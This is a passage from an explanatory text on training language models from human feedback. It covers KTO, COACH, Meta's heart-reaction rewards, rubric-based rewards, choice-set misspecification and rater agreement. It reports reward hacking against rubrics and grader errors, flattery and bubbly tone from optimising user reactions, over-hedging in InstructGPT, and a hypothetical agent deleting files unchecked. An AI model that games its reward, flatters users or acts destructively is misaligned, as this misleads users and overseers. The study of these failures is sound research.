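bad answer: loss = λ_bad × [1 − σ(β(z − r))]

Training pushes r above the baseline for good answers and below it for bad ones. If the policy drifts in a way that raises r for good answers and the baseline by the same amount, the loss doesn't improve, so the policy has to make good answers more probable by more than its general drift.

The idea of a baseline comes from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. In this theory, losses also weigh more than equal gains, typically 2.25 times as much. KTO could represent this with a larger weight on bad answers, but its default weights are equal. When the data are unbalanced, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weighting the good answers so that in total they count 1 to 1.5 times as much as the bad ones. With ten bad answers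 for every good one, each good answer would count 10 to 15 times as much as a bad one. They suggest more weight on bad answers for tasks such as preventing toxic output.

KTO also treats surprising labels differently from DPO. In DPO, the force of a label approaches its maximum when the policy strongly contradicts the label. In KTO, with both weights at 1, the force is P × (1 − P), where P is σ(β(r − z)). This is 0.25 when r equals the baseline z, but falls to 0.10 when β(r − z) is 2 or −2, and to 0.007 at 5 or −5. A thumbs up on an answer that the policy has made very improbable therefore has little effect. Like Christiano and colleagues' allowance for slips, this limits the damage from misclicks but also discounts surprising labels that are correct.

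In the experiments, KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. With one 7-billion-parameter model, KTO still beat DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the good answers. With another, they kept only one answer per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. The KTO model's answers then beat a set of known good answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for DPO trained on all the pairs, a difference within the margin of error.

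These results show that the loss can work without pairs, but they don't test real thumbs. The researchers made most of their labels from existing comparisons by calling each chosen answer good and each rejected answer bad, an assumption they describe as naive. A person who preferred one of two excellent answers might have given both a thumbs up. Real thumbs also come from people who decide for themselves whether to click, and whose standards may change.

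### Praise depends on how well the learner is doing

Researchers ran into the problem of changing standards years earlier, when they had people train robots and game-playing programs with live praise and criticism. The simplest approach treats each signal as a reward and has the learner maximise the total, but this can teach it to repeat a loop of actions that keeps earning praise.

In *TAMER* (2008), Knox and Stone described a system that learned to predict the trainer's approval of each action and took the action with the highest predicted approval. It didn't add up future approval, because a trainer who praises a move has presumably already considered its consequences. People used this method to teach a program to play Tetris, and by its third game it cleared more than 50 lines on average. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), Knox and Stone conjectured that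 trainers would expect more as the learner improved, but did not test this.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested it with a virtual dog. Online participants had to train the dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After every step, they moved a slider between −50 (strong punishment) and 50 (strong praise). The researchers told participants the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. In the first two rounds, the dog behaved as described. In the third, every dog took the "alright" route, which avoided the green squares but wasn't the shortest.

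The first step of that third round was identical in all three groups. People who had seen a bad dog gave the step an average of +9.8, those who had seen an alright dog gave it −18.3, and those who had seen a good one gave it −10.8. People praised the step when it was an improvement and punished it otherwise, even if the dog was simply no better than before, so a fixed reward for that step could not fit all three groups.

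MacGlashan and colleagues instead interpret feedback as an estimate of the advantage, which is how much better an action is than what the learner currently does on average:

advantage = value of the action − average value under the current policy

Suppose three actions have values of 1, 2 and 3. If the learner nearly always takes the worst action, the middle one has an advantage of about +1 and deserves praise, but its advantage drops to about −1 once the learner nearly always takes the best. The best action's own advantage falls from about 2 to 0 as the learner adopts it, which would explain why trainers give less praise over time.

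Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses each signal to change the policy directly. Praise makes the recent action more probable, and criticism makes it less probable. An experiment with a small wheeled robot showed how this differs from TAMER. The trainer used many quick rewards to teach the robot to stay still near a ball, then taught it to drive forward near a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, and the trainer gave it a single reward. TAMER responded by lowering its estimate of the value of staying still, so the robot drove forward, whereas under COACH any praise makes the action more probable.

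COACH learned all five behaviours the researchers tried, each in under two minutes, but the trainer was one of the researchers and knew how to use it. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) later found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH can perform sub-optimally even when the feedback is the action's advantage, and proved that a modified version converges.

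The dog experiment involved a visible learner and immediate feedback, but chatbot users also have expectations based on earlier answers. The rise in "both are bad" votes on Chatbot Arena fits the same pattern. If standards do rise, an answer that got a thumbs up two years ago might get a thumbs down now, and pooling old and new ratings would give the reward model conflicting labels for similar answers.

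### Clicks from users

Thumbs and emoji reactions from a product cost little to collect and come from people with real needs, but few users leave them. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training at Meta on the heart reactions users can give its chatbot's answers. Only about 0.1% of answers get one. Hearts are most common in emotional conversations with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and people often use them to end a conversation warmly.

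Developers must decide how to interpret the other 99.9%. TAMER made no update when the trainer gave no signal, because the trainer might have been satisfied or might have stopped paying attention. Meta labelled a heart as 1 and its absence as 0, and trained a classifier to predict hearts. Under this labelling, silence counts against an answer, whether the user disliked it, was content with it or never reacts to anything.

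The training set had a million examples, with enough extra hearts added to make them 10% of the total. This inflates the predicted probabilities, so when the classifier gives an answer a 50% chance of a heart, the real chance is about 0.9%. The ranking of the answers doesn't change, which is enough for choosing between them. But the answers are ranked by how likely they are to get a heart, and a useful answer to a tax question may get fewer hearts than a friendly remark.

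Meta chose hearts partly because they correlated with continued use. When the share of hearts on a user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. For thumbs up, the odds were 5% higher. People who enjoy chatting with an AI may both click more and come back more, so this doesn't show that better answers caused people to return.

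The classifier did predict behaviour well across different models. For ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had not trained to earn hearts, its average prediction correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. Meta then trained a model with rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. Hearts rose by 9.7% with a small weight on the hearts reward and by 28% with a weight three times as large.

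At a typical rate of 10 hearts per 10,000 answers, a 28% increase adds about three hearts. But the training affected all the answers, making their tone more positive and bubbly and lowering their scores for helpfulness and safety. Pushing harder for hearts could also lead the model to end answers with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". The classifier penalised justified refusals because users seldom react warmly to them, and filtering the data barely helped. OpenAI similarly named thumbs data as one of the causes of the flattery in a GPT-4o update that it withdrew in 2025.

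### What users do next

What users do after an answer can also show what they thought of it. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish explicit feedback, which people give deliberately, from implicit feedback, which a system must infer from other behaviour. Han and colleagues list several possible implicit signals, including the tone of the next message, whether the conversation continues and whether the user returns the next day. These cover far more conversations than clicks do but are harder to interpret. Someone who leaves after one answer may have found what they needed or given up.

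A follow-up message is often a clearer signal. If a user repeats a question in different words, the first answer probably missed the point, and a developer could label it bad and train on it with KTO. But a good-or-bad label leaves out what the user said was wrong.

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes a way to use that information. The researchers searched two public collections of conversations for messages in which users complained about the previous answer. For each complaint, they generated a new answer that dealt with it and trained the model to give that answer to the original request. If a user asked for more detail, for example, the model would learn to give more detail the first time.

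This works if the complaint shows something the model should have known from the original request. But a user may ask for more detail because the first answer made them curious, or because they know more about the subject than most people who ask. In those cases, the original answer was reasonable, and the training teaches the model to give longer answers to people who didn't want them. The paper's subtitle calls user feedback "noisy as a learning signal".

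## Demonstrations, edits, written comments and rubrics

A user who complains about an answer gives more information than one who clicks thumbs down, because the complaint describes what was wrong. Raters can give this kind of detail deliberately. Suppose the prompt is again "Can I freeze cooked rice?" and the policy answers, "Yes. Leave the rice on the counter overnight to cool, then freeze it in a sealed bag." The "yes" is right, but rice left out overnight can cause food poisoning.

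### Five ways to correct one answer

A rater can ignore the flawed answer and write a good one. This is a demonstration, and training makes the policy more likely to produce the same text. The loss has a term for each word or word fragment:

loss = −Σ ln π(next fragment | prompt and earlier fragments)

When the policy is trained on a demonstration, a token it gave a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the loss, and one it gave 1% adds 4.6. The policy therefore learns most from the words it gave the lowest probability, whether they contain the safety advice or only reflect the rater's phrasing. The demonstration also doesn't directly show that the original advice was dangerous.

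The rater could instead change only the dangerous part, so the answer reads "Yes. Cool the rice within an hour, then freeze it in a sealed bag." A developer can then use the original and the edited version like any other comparison, with the edited version as the preferred answer. Because the two differ in only a few words, the reason for the preference is clearer than with two separately written answers. In DPO, the shared opening "Yes" cancels out of the loss because the policy gives it the same probability in both. But the comparison shows only that the edit improved the answer, and the edited version may still contain an error the rater missed.

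Highlighting "Leave the rice on the counter overnight" as harmful takes less effort. Training can then give the highlighted words a reward of −1 and all other words 0. A single low reward for the whole answer would also make the correct "Yes" less likely. However, the highlight doesn't show what to write instead, so the policy has to find something better by trial and error.

A language model can revise a flawed answer when given the prompt, the answer and a written comment, such as "Rice left out overnight can make people ill, so say to cool it within an hour". The policy then trains on the revision as if a person had written it, or on the pair of old and new answers. The study of user complaints in chatbot conversations used the first method. Using a model spares the rater from writing the revision, but the result depends on whether the model applies the comment correctly and leaves the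 rest of the answer unchanged.

A rubric differs from all of these because it applies to any answer the policy might give. An expert writes down what a good answer should and shouldn't contain, and a grading model checks each item. An invented rubric for the rice question might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Original answer | Edited answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says yes | 3 | True | True |
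| Says to cool the rice within an hour | 4 | False | True |
| Explains how to reheat it | 1 | False | False |
| Advises leaving rice out for hours | −4 | True | False |

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a formula that gives credit both for meeting positive criteria and for avoiding the faults that negative criteria describe:

reward = (weights of positive criteria met + sizes of negative weights avoided) / (total size of all weights)

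The original answer gets 3/12, or 0.25, and the edited one gets 11/12, or 0.92.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) contrasts yes-or-no checklists, which are easy to add up but coarse, with written critiques, which can express more but are hard to turn into a number. A rubric's wording and layout can also change the scores a grading model gives.

### What expert-written rubrics add

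In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison of these kinds of feedback. They used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations, each with its own rubric written by physicians. They trained versions of a seven-billion-parameter model on about 3,500 of the prompts and tested them on 1,000 others. In the versions that used rubrics, a language model read the whole rubric and gave each answer a single score.

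| Source of the training signal | Test score |
|---|---|
| Expert answers to imitate | 20.4% |
| A language model's score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| The same, with a reference answer for comparison | 31.7% |
| Rubrics by a model with no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubrics by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubrics by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics did much better than imitation, but the test favoured rubrics because the ones physicians wrote also determined the test scores. The same small model, GPT-4o-mini, was the judge in both training and evaluation, so a policy could have scored higher by learning that judge's biases.

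The comparison among rubrics is less open to these objections. A model wrote better rubrics when it had a reference answer, and those rubrics worked about as well as the ones physicians wrote. Expert knowledge can apparently come from a good answer as well as from a checklist. Gunjal and colleagues also tried one generic rubric for every prompt, with items such as "the response is concise", and it did worse than rubrics written for individual prompts.

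In the main experiments, letting the judge weigh the criteria also worked better than adding up fixed weights. The researchers set those weights by hand: 1.0 for an essential item, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied whether models follow complicated instructions. Experts working for a contractor wrote 1,645 conversations for Meta, keeping only those in which a model had failed. Each prompt's writer also wrote its rubric of up to 20 criteria, so the rubric should reflect what the writer meant. Other people then reviewed it.

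Meta needed far more rubrics for training than experts could write. It therefore trained one model to write rubrics, using a small set of expert examples, and another to grade answers, using grades given by people. Training with these models raised Llama 4 Maverick's score on the expert-written test by 6.7 percentage points.

*Autorubric* (2026) describes a smaller experiment that trained a model directly on expert-written criteria. The experiment used 80% of the 402 single-turn prompts from Meta's set for training, with an average of 7.4 criteria per prompt across the 402. The average score on the remaining prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795. The researchers also used scores on those remaining prompts to choose which version of the model to keep, which tends to inflate the gain. The grading cost about $12.

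### Scoring well against an incomplete rubric

A rubric writer has to foresee errors that a rater could notice just by reading the answer. Mahmoud and colleagues show why this matters in a study that trained a model on medical and science prompts with machine-written rubrics, then had a panel of three stronger language models check the results.

Some of the apparent progress was grading error. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, of the criteria it marked as newly met by the medical policy, the share that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65% over training. With a stronger grader, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. Both graders made similar mistakes, such as giving full credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion.

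The stronger grader could not compensate for what the rubrics left out. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it judged medical answers by the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged without them. On seven-point scales, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

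The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. During training, the share of these criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for criteria about correctness or things to avoid fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers also grew longer and contained more false claims. The evidence is correlational, and the researchers did not test whether rebalancing the rubrics would fix the problem.

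The physicians' rubrics in HealthBench have a milder version of the same imbalance, with 76.1% of the weight on things to include. Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar pattern when they evaluated the policies with these rubrics, so having experts write the rubrics doesn't remove the problem. But the judges that preferred the original model were also language models, so the study doesn't show what doctors or patients would have preferred.

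### One formula for many kinds of feedback

If developers want to combine demonstrations, edits and comparisons, they need a common way to interpret them. Jeon and colleagues treat each piece of feedback as a noisy choice from a set of options. The probability of choosing option c from the set C, given a reward function r, is:

P(c | r, C) = e^(β × r(ψ(c))) / Σ e^(β × r(ψ(c′)))

The sum runs over every option c′ in C. The function ψ, called the grounding, maps each option to behaviour that has a reward. If an option corresponds to several behaviours, the formula uses their average reward. The rationality parameter β describes how reliably the person picks high-reward options, and is unrelated to the β in DPO. The person chooses at random when β is 0 and almost always picks the best option when β is large. With two options and β at 1, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model.

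| Feedback | Options the person chose from | Behaviour the choice represents |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two answers on the screen | The chosen answer |
| Demonstration | Every answer the person could have written | The answer they wrote |
| Edit | The original and the edited version | The edited version |
| Marking the best passage | Every passage of the same length | The marked passage |
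| Comment | Everything the person could have said | All answers that fit the comment |

The entry for marked passages was a hypothetical example of how to extend the method. If people marked the worst passage, as in the rice example, the reward would change sign. Either way, the mark is relative to the rest of the answer. The worst passage of an excellent answer may still be good, so a fixed reward of −1 would punish it unfairly.

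The entry for comments helps explain why reading a comment literally can fail. Jeon and colleagues give the example of telling a robot not to go into the water. A robot that never moves has obeyed, but someone who wanted it to stay still would probably have said so. Similarly, a policy that refused to discuss rice would satisfy a comment telling it not to recommend leaving rice out, but that interpretation is less likely given what else the person could have said.

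A rubric fits what Jeon and colleagues call a proxy reward, which a designer writes with particular situations in mind. Jeon and colleagues treat a proxy reward as evidence about what the designer wants, reliable in those situations but perhaps not in others. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, training instead treated the rubric score as the goal itself.

A rater's choice of format can also be evidence of their judgement. A rater who could have rewritten the answer but corrected only one phrase probably thought the rest was acceptable.

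### Assuming the wrong options

The developer knows which options a person chose between in a comparison, but has to guess which options they considered when they wrote a demonstration or made an edit. A wrong guess can teach the model something false.

Suppose the flawed rice answer also began with a long introduction, and the rater corrected the safety advice but left the introduction in. If the rater's only options were the original and the edited version, the edit gives no evidence about whether they liked the introduction, because both versions contain it. But if the learner is designed to assume that the rater also considered and rejected a safe version without the introduction, it will treat the edit as evidence that the rater preferred to keep the introduction.

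Suppose safe advice adds 2 points of reward, and the introduction adds 1 point if the rater likes it and subtracts 1 if not, with the two cases equally likely at the start. The mistaken assumption then raises the probability that the rater likes introductions from 50% to 72% when β is 1, and to 95% when β is 3. If the rater never thought about the introduction, the probability should have stayed at 50%.

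*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, larger pack. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. The same mistake could happen in a comparison if a rater skims one of the two answers, even though both are on the screen.

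Researchers tested how a learner's mistakes about which options a person had affect what it learns, using simulated grids where an agent had to reach a goal and avoid lava. Most mistakes did little damage, and some even helped by chance. The worst results came when the learner wrongly assumed the person could have chosen the best option and also left out some options the person did have. In one such case, the person had only bad routes and chose the one with slightly less lava. Every other route the learner considered was shorter and had less lava, so it concluded that the person wanted long routes through lava.

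The average loss in this worst category was 2.06 points of reward. When the assumed set contained all the person's real options plus a better one they didn't have, the average loss was 0.23. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest erring towards a larger set. This can still mislead, as in the rice example, but it avoids the cases in which the person's choice looks like the worst one available.

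### Overestimating how reliable people are

β often matters little when there is only one type of feedback, because doubling β changes the predictions in the same way as doubling every reward. It matters when the learner already has beliefs about the size of the rewards, or combines feedback of different quality. For example, a higher β for demonstrations than for comparisons gives each demonstration more weight.

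*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) found that setting β too high does more harm than setting it too low. If a person never makes mistakes, the true reward function fits their choices best at any positive β. But suppose the person mistakenly picks an answer whose reward is 1 point lower than the alternative's. Under the true reward function, that choice has a probability of 27% if β is 1, but only 0.7% if β is 5. At the higher value, one mistake is enough to make the learner nearly rule out the true reward function. Setting β too low mainly makes the learner update less on each choice.

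Developers can measure β by giving people a known goal and checking how well their feedback matches it. One study tried this with seven people, who gave demonstrations and comparisons in a grid game. The controls for demonstrating were deliberately slippery, so even people who knew the right route would make errors. Compared with a default β of 1, the measured values improved learning from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons. They helped most when the system could choose which kind of feedback to request. The study was small, and measuring β this way requires a task where the developer already knows the right answer.

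The best kind of feedback to request also depends on β. In experiments by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were most useful at the start and comparisons were most useful later, for fine-tuning. Ghosal and colleagues found in simulations that when people were unreliable, comparisons gave more information from the start. A careless person could demonstrate almost anything, whereas a comparison can limit them to two informative options. Fitting β to people's feedback also helped when simulated people made some systematic errors, such as caring too much about immediate rewards. It didn't help when they were too optimistic or pessimistic about their chances. The best-fitting β then varied more between goals, and when the bias was strong, no reward function made the formula fit their behaviour well.

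### Six kinds of feedback in simulation

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of feedback in ten simulated environments: six robots learning to move, a robot arm pushing an object and three driving tasks. A program produced all the feedback from the true reward or from expert policies trained on that reward.

| Feedback | How the program produced it |
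|---|---|
| Rating | Sorted clips into ten bands by their total reward |
| Comparison | Picked the clip with more reward, leaving out near-ties |
| Demonstration | Recorded an expert policy |
| Correction | Had an expert replay the clip from the same start, and kept the result if it was better |
| Description | Grouped similar situations and actions, and gave each group its average reward |
| Descriptive preference | Picked the better of two such groups |

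A description therefore resembles a general comment such as "leaning far forward is bad", but with an exact number attached. Each type supplied about 10,000 items for training a reward model. Training used the Bradley–Terry loss for comparisons, corrections, descriptive preferences and demonstrations, with each expert clip in the demonstrations treated as preferred to random behaviour. It used squared error for ratings and descriptions.

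Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally produced the best policies, with exceptions such as a swimming robot that learned best from demonstrations. Other types of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the environments, and Metz and colleagues say this challenges the assumption that comparisons are the best kind. In three environments, some types of feedback produced policies that performed as well as the experts. In others, including the swimming robot and a four-legged one, every type did much worse than training on the true reward.

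The researchers then added random errors to the feedback. In the two environments they show in detail, where simulated robots learn to run or walk, descriptions held up best. Rewards learned from ratings and comparisons lost more of their correlation with the true reward. Rewards learned from demonstrations had a low correlation to begin with, and noise changed it less. For corrections, moderate noise sometimes improved the final policy, perhaps because it kept the reward model from relying too much on small differences between similar clips.

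However, a learned reward's correlation with the true reward was a poor predictor of success. A humanoid robot trained on learned rewards that correlated relatively weakly with the true one performed almost as well as the expert, while the four-legged robot performed poorly despite a high correlation. Averaging the six reward models matched the best single type for one running robot but did no better than the average type for a walking one.

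These experiments show how much a learner can learn from each type of feedback when the feedback is accurate or has a known kind of error, but they can't show which type people would be best at giving. The main argument for comparisons is that people find them easier, but the program could produce every type equally easily, with errors of comparable size in each. Descriptions had an extra advantage because each contained the true average reward for a group of situations, which no person could state. Unlike the program, people also get tired, misread clips and change their minds. Metz and colleagues call for studies with people to set realistic error levels, and they did not test language models.

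### Outcomes or decisions

Researchers also disagree about what people judge when they compare clips of behaviour. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people prefer the clip with more total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people are closer to judging how good the decisions in each clip were.

One of their examples has two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is about to crash, but the clip ends before it hits the wall. In the second, the car avoids a likely crash but gets scraped. Only the scrape lowers the reward within the clip, so the first clip has the higher total reward, although most people would presumably choose the second.

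Knox and colleagues measure the quality of decisions by regret, which is how much worse each action was than the best one available. With V(s) for the reward that the best policy could expect from situation s, and Q(s, a) for what it could expect after first taking action a:

regret of a clip = Σ [V(s) − Q(s, a)]

P(A over B) = σ(regret of B − regret of A)

Suppose every step has a reward of −1 and the goal is 5 steps away. A clip of two steps towards the goal and a clip of two steps away from it both have a total reward of −2. The first has a regret of 0. The second has a regret of 4, because the agent has used two steps and needs two more to return to where it started. A model based on total reward predicts an even split between the clips, but one based on regret predicts that people will choose the first 98% of the time.

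To test this with people, the researchers taught participants a delivery game on a grid, with rewards and costs in dollars, then asked them to compare short clips. They kept 1,812 choices from 50 people who had understood the game. Regret predicted the choices better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for total reward and 0.69 for guessing. When the researchers learned rewards from fewer than about 90 choices, the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often. With 180 or more, both models always did.

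Comparing clips by regret can also reveal whether each step earns or costs points, which comparing equally long clips by total reward can't. If every step earns 1 point instead of costing 1, the agent should avoid the goal and keep collecting points. The totals for two equally long clips rise by the same amount, 2 points per step, so their comparison under total reward stays the same. Their regret changes because different actions are now best.

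The human experiment doesn't fully establish that people judge decisions rather than outcomes. Nothing in the game happened by chance, so a good decision always led to a better position. Without chance, regret makes the same predictions as the sum of the reward in the clip and the change in the agent's prospects. The experiment is good evidence that people consider what will happen after the clip ends, but it can't show whether they would prefer a sensible decision with an unlucky outcome to a foolish one with a lucky outcome, such as buying a winning lottery ticket.

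A wrong assumption about how people judge also changes what the learned number means. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers the case where people judge by regret but the learner assumes they judge by total reward. The learned number then measures how good an action is compared with the best alternative, but the learner treats it as a reward. The best move in a hopeless position would therefore score as well as the best move in a winning one.

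The distinction between judging an outcome and judging a decision mostly disappears for a chatbot that gives one answer to one prompt, because there is only one step to judge. It matters more for a model that works through a long task. If a coding agent deletes files without checking them and happens to lose nothing important, a rater who judges the outcome may approve, but one who judges the decision should not.

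### Training raters to fit the formula

Developers could try to make people's choices fit the formula instead of finding a formula that fits people. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested several ways to do this with the delivery game. Everyone learned the same rewards, so the aim was to change how people used those rewards to compare clips, not what they wanted.

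| Method | People per group | Shift towards total reward | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the total or regret on screen | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching it in one game, then using another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changing only the question | 9 | Small | Small, could be chance |

Showing people the numbers isn't possible in practice because it requires already knowing the reward. In the more realistic test, people learned the method in one game and applied it in another. The researchers suspect that having to calculate regret and learn a new game was too tiring. The untrained group was also already fairly close to the regret model, closer than the trained group was to total reward.

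The researchers replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" They also tried new questions in a version with tunnels that sent the vehicle to random places, so that outcomes could depend on luck as well as good decisions. Asking about decision-making had no clear effect there. They meant "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to draw attention to where the vehicle ended up, but it made people's choices fit regret significantly better. Developers therefore can't assume that raters will interpret a question as intended.

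The statistical tests count individual choices, and each group had only nine or ten people, so a few unusual participants could have a large influence on the results. Closer agreement with a formula didn't always lead to better learning. People who had learned to calculate total reward followed it closely, but the rewards learned from their choices led to comparatively poor policies. The researchers attribute this to the information that total reward leaves out.

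They suggest that developers might deliberately ask both kinds of question. Judgements of outcomes would show that winning the lottery is better than losing, and judgements of decisions would show that buying a ticket is a bad idea.

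## How far raters agree with each other and with themselves

In the delivery-game experiments, researchers changed one question and measured how people's choices shifted. Raters for commercial language models get pages of instructions that define a good answer, but they still disagree often. How a developer should handle the disagreement depends on its cause.

### Who the raters are and what developers tell them

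OpenAI hired its InstructGPT contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data company. Nineteen of them answered an anonymous survey reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest groups, at 22% each, followed by Americans at 17%. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly 90% had a university degree.

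Applicants first took a screening test in which they ranked answers and flagged sensitive text. OpenAI's researchers checked how often the results matched their own labels, with a rough cutoff of 75% on each task. They also graded applicants' written answers to delicate prompts. The people who passed therefore already tended to agree with the researchers.

The instructions OpenAI published for its final evaluations describe helpful, truthful and harmless answers. A helpful answer is clear, doesn't ramble and doesn't assume that "football" means American football. A truthful answer to "Why did Hillary Clinton go to jail?" has to reject the premise, because calling it unclear would mislead. A harmless answer avoids abuse, bad real-world advice and violent content that nobody asked for.

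Contractors normally had to put truthfulness and harmlessness before helpfulness, unless an answer was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or loans. In borderline cases, they had to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help them.

A contractor who follows these rules may have to reject an answer they personally like, so the label partly records OpenAI's policy. OpenAI's researchers say InstructGPT is aligned partly to their own preferences, because they wrote the instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room.

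OpenAI's researchers also suspect that the reward model may have learned to favour hedging in general because contractors were told to reward "epistemic humility", meaning a willingness to admit uncertainty. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. The researchers did not test their explanation.

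NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference is a more recent public example, with over 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. Wang and colleagues required raters to have a relevant degree for science questions, work experience for code and fluency for other languages. Raters of code had to check that programs had enough comments and followed established style. Raters of multilingual answers had to penalise any reply in the wrong language. NVIDIA let all raters search the web but prohibited them from using language models.

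The company that manages the raters may also affect their judgements. Scale AI's raters usually called one answer "better", while those at Translated, which handled the multilingual part, more often rated the two answers as nearly equal. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgements. The multilingual prompts may also have been easier, which would leave smaller differences between the answers.

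Researchers can't easily check whether raters follow such guidance. For the earlier HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues used a language model to classify the reasons raters wrote for their choices. Only 5.9% of the reasons mentioned style, which the researchers attribute to their advice to focus on substance. But people who have just read that advice will tend to write about substance even if style influenced them.

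OpenAI later deleted its published instructions, though Lambert recovered a copy. Lambert notes that the links from written instructions to data, and from data to a model's behaviour, remain largely unaudited.

### What counts as agreement

OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, which had not taken the screening test and produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. In an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time, so carelessness among the contractors is unlikely to be the main reason for disagreement.

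Rates from other datasets are hard to compare with these, partly because studies treat ties differently. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), a study of AI-generated research ideas, two people gave the same verdict 44% of the time and contradicted each other 10% of the time. In the remaining 46%, one person reported a tie and the other picked a winner. The agreement rate is 44% if those cases count as disagreements, 67% if each counts as half an agreement, as in Bansal and colleagues' comparison of scores and choices, and 90% if they count as agreements.

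| Judgements | What counts as agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, screened contractors | Two contractors make the same judgement | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT, unscreened contractors | The same | 77.3% |
| Chatbot answers, Bansal and colleagues | One person matches the majority of three others, with half credit if only one side reports a tie | 62.7% |
| Research ideas, *Distill, Debate, Discover* | Two people give the same verdict, including ties | 44.0% |
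| The same research ideas | Two people don't pick opposite winners | 90.0% |
| HelpSteer2 helpfulness scores | Weighted κ, before and after quality checks | 0.465, 0.706 |
| HelpSteer3 graded choices | Weighted κ, after filtering | 0.890 |

The last two rows use Cohen's κ (kappa), which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each side wins half the time, two people who click at random will agree on 50% of pairs. An agreement rate of 73% then gives a κ of only 0.46. NVIDIA used a weighted version, in which larger disagreements count for more:

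weighted κ = 1 − (average squared difference between two raters) / (average squared difference if their judgements were paired at random)

On NVIDIA's scale, −3 means the first answer is much better and 3 means the second is. When two raters prefer different answers, their scores are 2 points apart if both say "slightly better" and 6 points apart if both say "much better". These differences are squared before they are averaged, so they count as 4 and 36.

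For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues report that κ for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after at least two people had reviewed each judgement. For HelpSteer3, they report a κ of 0.890, calculated after keeping the three closest judgements for each pair and dropping pairs on which even these differed by more than 2 points. A rough calculation from the published spread of preferences suggests that κ would be about 0.7 even if the three judgements on every remaining pair differed as much as this filter allowed. The 0.890 is therefore weak evidence of how often raters agreed before the filtering.

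### Error, ambiguity and taste

Raters may disagree because one of them has made a mistake. In the rice example, one rater might not notice the advice to leave cooked rice out overnight. More careful checking would fix this, and so would a majority vote if most raters notice the advice.

Raters may also disagree because a prompt is ambiguous. "How long does rice keep?" could be about cooked or uncooked rice, in a fridge or a cupboard, and two careful raters may judge the answers by different readings. OpenAI's contractors marked 7.9% of the prompts used to train the reward model as ambiguous. More context from the user could resolve the ambiguity, whereas extra votes would only show which reading is more common.

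Raters may also disagree because they want different things, even when they've understood everything. One may prefer short answers and another thorough ones, or they may differ on whether a chatbot should take sides on a political question. The Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues used questions of this kind. Checking won't resolve these disagreements, so a developer has to decide whose preference to follow or build a system that adapts to each user.

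Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA dropped pairs with large disagreements because the task was probably too subjective or some raters had missed something important. Their filter can't distinguish between these cases. Rater oversight is a good reason to remove a label, but removing subjective tasks means that the dataset underrepresents the questions on which people's tastes differ most.

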